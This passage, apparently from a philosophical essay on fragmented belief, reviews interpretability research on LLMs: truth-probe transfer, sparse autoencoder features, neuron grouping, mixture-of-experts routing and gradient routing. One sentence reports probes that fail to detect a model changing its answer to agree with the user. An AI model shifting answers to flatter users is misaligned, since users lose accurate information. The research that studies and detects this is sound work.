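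The direction also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues scored probes by how often they ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on statements counting how many of two cities were in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original.

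In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) asked a slightly different question, which is whether a model's activations show that its own answer is right. They trained probes on seven sets of questions. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked fairly well on each other's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of probe directions were closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

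In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures don't rule out a common direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to each other, but did little better than chance at detecting when the model changed an answer to agree with the user. One probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every kind, so there was a common direction that training on one kind at a time had not found.

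Azizian and colleagues had a similar result, but interpreted it as a sum of specific directions, whereas the other group saw a general direction. A probe trained on all seven sets did almost as well as the separate probes, and so did adding the separate directions together. They took this as evidence that the directions were distinct, since overlapping ones should have interfered when added.

How similar two directions seem also depends on the measure. The usual measure treats all dimensions equally, though Ying and colleagues' data varied along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. This measure explained 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gave more weight to the dimensions along which the data varied explained 98 percent.

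One could try to settle this by changing the activations to see which directions affect the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues did this in a smaller model, most of the specific directions increased its preference for correct answers, while the general one reduced it. This favors the specific directions, but the effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which suited the specific directions.

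These results are weaker evidence about fragments than they may seem, since beliefs with the same format can belong to different fragments, as Lewis's did. Conversely, a model might mark truth differently in arithmetic and geography but still easily work out the combined population of two cities.

### Features in dictionaries of different sizes

Neurons, the individual units in a network, once seemed promising as its basic parts, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. The researcher sets the number of features in advance. Training then minimizes

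reconstruction error + *λ* × a penalty for using features,

which works much like the score for Jack's access tables. Here too, someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

If dictionaries converged on the same features as they got larger, those features would be good candidates for the parts of the model's information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for a newer model. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something, while others made it worse because they repeated what was already there. The researchers sorted the features in advance using a similarity cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for the other model, both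 chosen after looking at the data.

Larger dictionaries combined old features as well as dividing them more finely. Leask and colleagues explain why with a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger dictionary contains no new information, but it incurs a smaller penalty because it describes each picture with fewer features.

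They then trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, to see whether they could be broken down into simpler ones. It represented each of the 49,152 features as a combination of about four of 2,304 simpler features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given one of these combinations, a language model picked the correct description of the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. However, the combinations explained only about 55 percent of the variation in the original features.

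Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are uncertain whether a unique set of basic units exists. Their position is close to the modeler's view of fragments. Even with a unique set, a theorist would still need a rule for grouping beliefs into fragments, because features are more like concepts than like bodies of belief. For example, the model could use its feature for Einstein in both true and false statements about him.

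### Neurons and weights in groups

Another approach is to group the parts of a network by how strongly they are connected, then check whether each group, or module, holds a particular body of knowledge. Besides the usual choice of method and threshold, the researcher has to decide what counts as a part.

In the four-weight network, whether the Paris and Rome facts share weights depends on the choice of coordinates. With *x* and *y*, both facts use all four weights. Now let *u* = (*x* + *y*)/2 and *v* = (*x* − *y*)/2. The outputs 3*x* + *y* and 3*x* − *y* become 4*u* + 2*v* and 2*u* + 4*v*, and the network computes the same answers as before. But Paris is now (1, 0) and Rome is (0, 1), so Paris uses only the two weights on *u*, Rome uses only the two on *v*, and they share none.

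Each neuron in a real network does more to its input than add and multiply, so there is more reason to consider neurons the real parts than there was for *x* and *y*. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for neurons that its selection method picked out for exactly one domain of text. It then tested whether neurons for the same domain were concentrated in the same sub-networks. If neurons for medicine were 10 percent of all such neurons but 30 percent of those in one sub-network, that sub-network would have three times its expected share. Every domain had some sub-networks with more than their expected share, at every layer and at all four levels of strictness tried.

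This is evidence of real structure, since the result held when the selection rule changed. But each sub-network also contained neurons for other domains, and the researchers had chosen the domains beforehand. The result shows that neurons for the same kind of text tend to be near each other, but not that the model keeps its medical facts separate from its other facts when it answers a question.

### Experts and routers

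The sub-networks in that study were there by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The designers specify which weights belong to which expert, so we seem to know the model's internal divisions in a way we don't know those of a human mind. But training determines what each expert does.

Researchers disagree about the result. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a 2024 study of Mixtral, a model of this type, which found little difference in which experts handled texts from different sources. The study concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* contrasts two possibilities, that each expert has one coherent domain or a scattered collection of very small ones. If experts had coherent domains that matched the sources, most would receive almost nothing from a given source,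 and a few would receive many times their normal share.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, with roles that vary by layer. Experts in early layers join pieces of words, middle ones handle syntax, deeper ones retrieve knowledge about particular domains, and late ones handle formatting. One expert in the model OLMoE specialized in citations of patents and court cases.

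*GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on a Russian model, recorded how often each expert in every layer was active for a text, then grouped texts with similar patterns across all the layers. There were groups for sports, cooking, biology and programming. A topic can therefore show up in the overall routing pattern even if no single expert specializes in it.

Results for language are also mixed. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers favored each expert for Hebrew and for English, and counted a relative difference of more than 0.1 as specialization. In a Qwen model, 56.2 percent of the experts specialized in one of the languages, but only about a quarter did in a Nemotron model. A stricter cutoff could only have lowered both figures.

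An expert is also not a fragment in the sense that matters for explaining behavior. It can't answer a question by itself, because each token also passes through shared parts of the model and through experts in other layers. Counting each combination of experts as a fragment would produce too many fragments, as would giving an access table a row for every cue. If a layer has eight experts and uses two for each token, there are 28 possible pairs, and two such layers allow 784 combinations.

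### Testing the criteria on a known division

Gradient routing gives a researcher more control over what each part learns. During training, a calculation called the gradient determines how to adjust each weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that blocks or reduces these adjustments in chosen parts of the network, depending on the text. A researcher could let everything from one newsletter adjust only region 1 and everything from the other adjust only region 2. She would then know in advance where the model had learned each fact, and could see which of the four criteria recovered the division:

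| Criterion | What she would do | Result that matches the division |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access | Ask for every fact with many kinds of prompt | Facts from one region are available under the same prompts |
| Joint use | Ask two-hop questions | The model combines facts within a region more easily than between regions |
| Common storage | Switch off one region | Only the facts from its newsletter disappear |
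| Co-activation | Measure which region affects each answer | One region at a time guides the answers |

She would need a second model trained on the same newsletters without the routing, because learning facts from different sources might separate them anyway.

It isn't clear whether anyone has run a test of this kind. The studies of experts compare the experts with topics, languages and types of text. Even a perfect match wouldn't show whether a model could combine a fact from one expert with a fact from another.

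The most informative result would be a mismatch between how the model stores facts and how it uses them. Suppose switching off region 1 removed exactly the facts from the first newsletter, but with both regions on, the model recalled all the facts equally well and combined them freely. The model would then be like Tom if he had two stores but searched both so quickly that the division didn't show. The separate storage would explain what happened when a region failed, but not any lapse while both regions were working.

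### Poor search or poor organization

Bendaña and Mandelbaum could not determine whether a person's lapse comes from poor organization or a poor search. With a neural network, full access to the mechanism settles part of this question. When a model fails to use a fact, its weights may contain no association that would produce the answer, as seems to happen with facts it has learned in only one direction. The association may also exist without the prompt triggering it, or the model may compute what it needs and then not use it. Researchers can help distinguish these cases by recording the activations when the model recalls the fact and copying them into a run where it fails. If the right answer now appears, the later layers could use the information, and the failure came earlier.

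The remaining question is whether that earlier failure was one of search or of organization. In an office, the clerk is separate from the cabinets, but in a network the same weights determine both what is retrieved and which inputs retrieve it. Suppose the words "the Eternal City" give the four-weight network the input (1, 0). The output is (3, 3), which stands for no country. A researcher could change an earlier layer so that the words produce (1, −1), the input for Rome. Or she could add a neuron to this layer that changes the output for (1, 0) to (2, 4). The first repair looks like a better search and the second like better organization, but both correct the same failure. A repair can work somewhere other than where the problem was, as Hase and colleagues' edits suggest.

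A mixture-of-experts model has a clearer boundary, because the router is a separate part. If the model answers correctly when a researcher makes the router select a different expert, the natural explanation is that this expert had the information and the router had failed to select it. By Bendaña and Mandelbaum's standard, the failure would also be one of organization. They identify stores partly by their patterns of access, which include the router's choices, so changing the router could change how many stores there are.

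The researcher faces a version of the same problem. If a probe trained on geography fails on arithmetic, the model may have separate directions for truth in the two subjects, or it may have a shared one that her method didn't find. She can't tell which just by having access to every weight, because she still has to search them.
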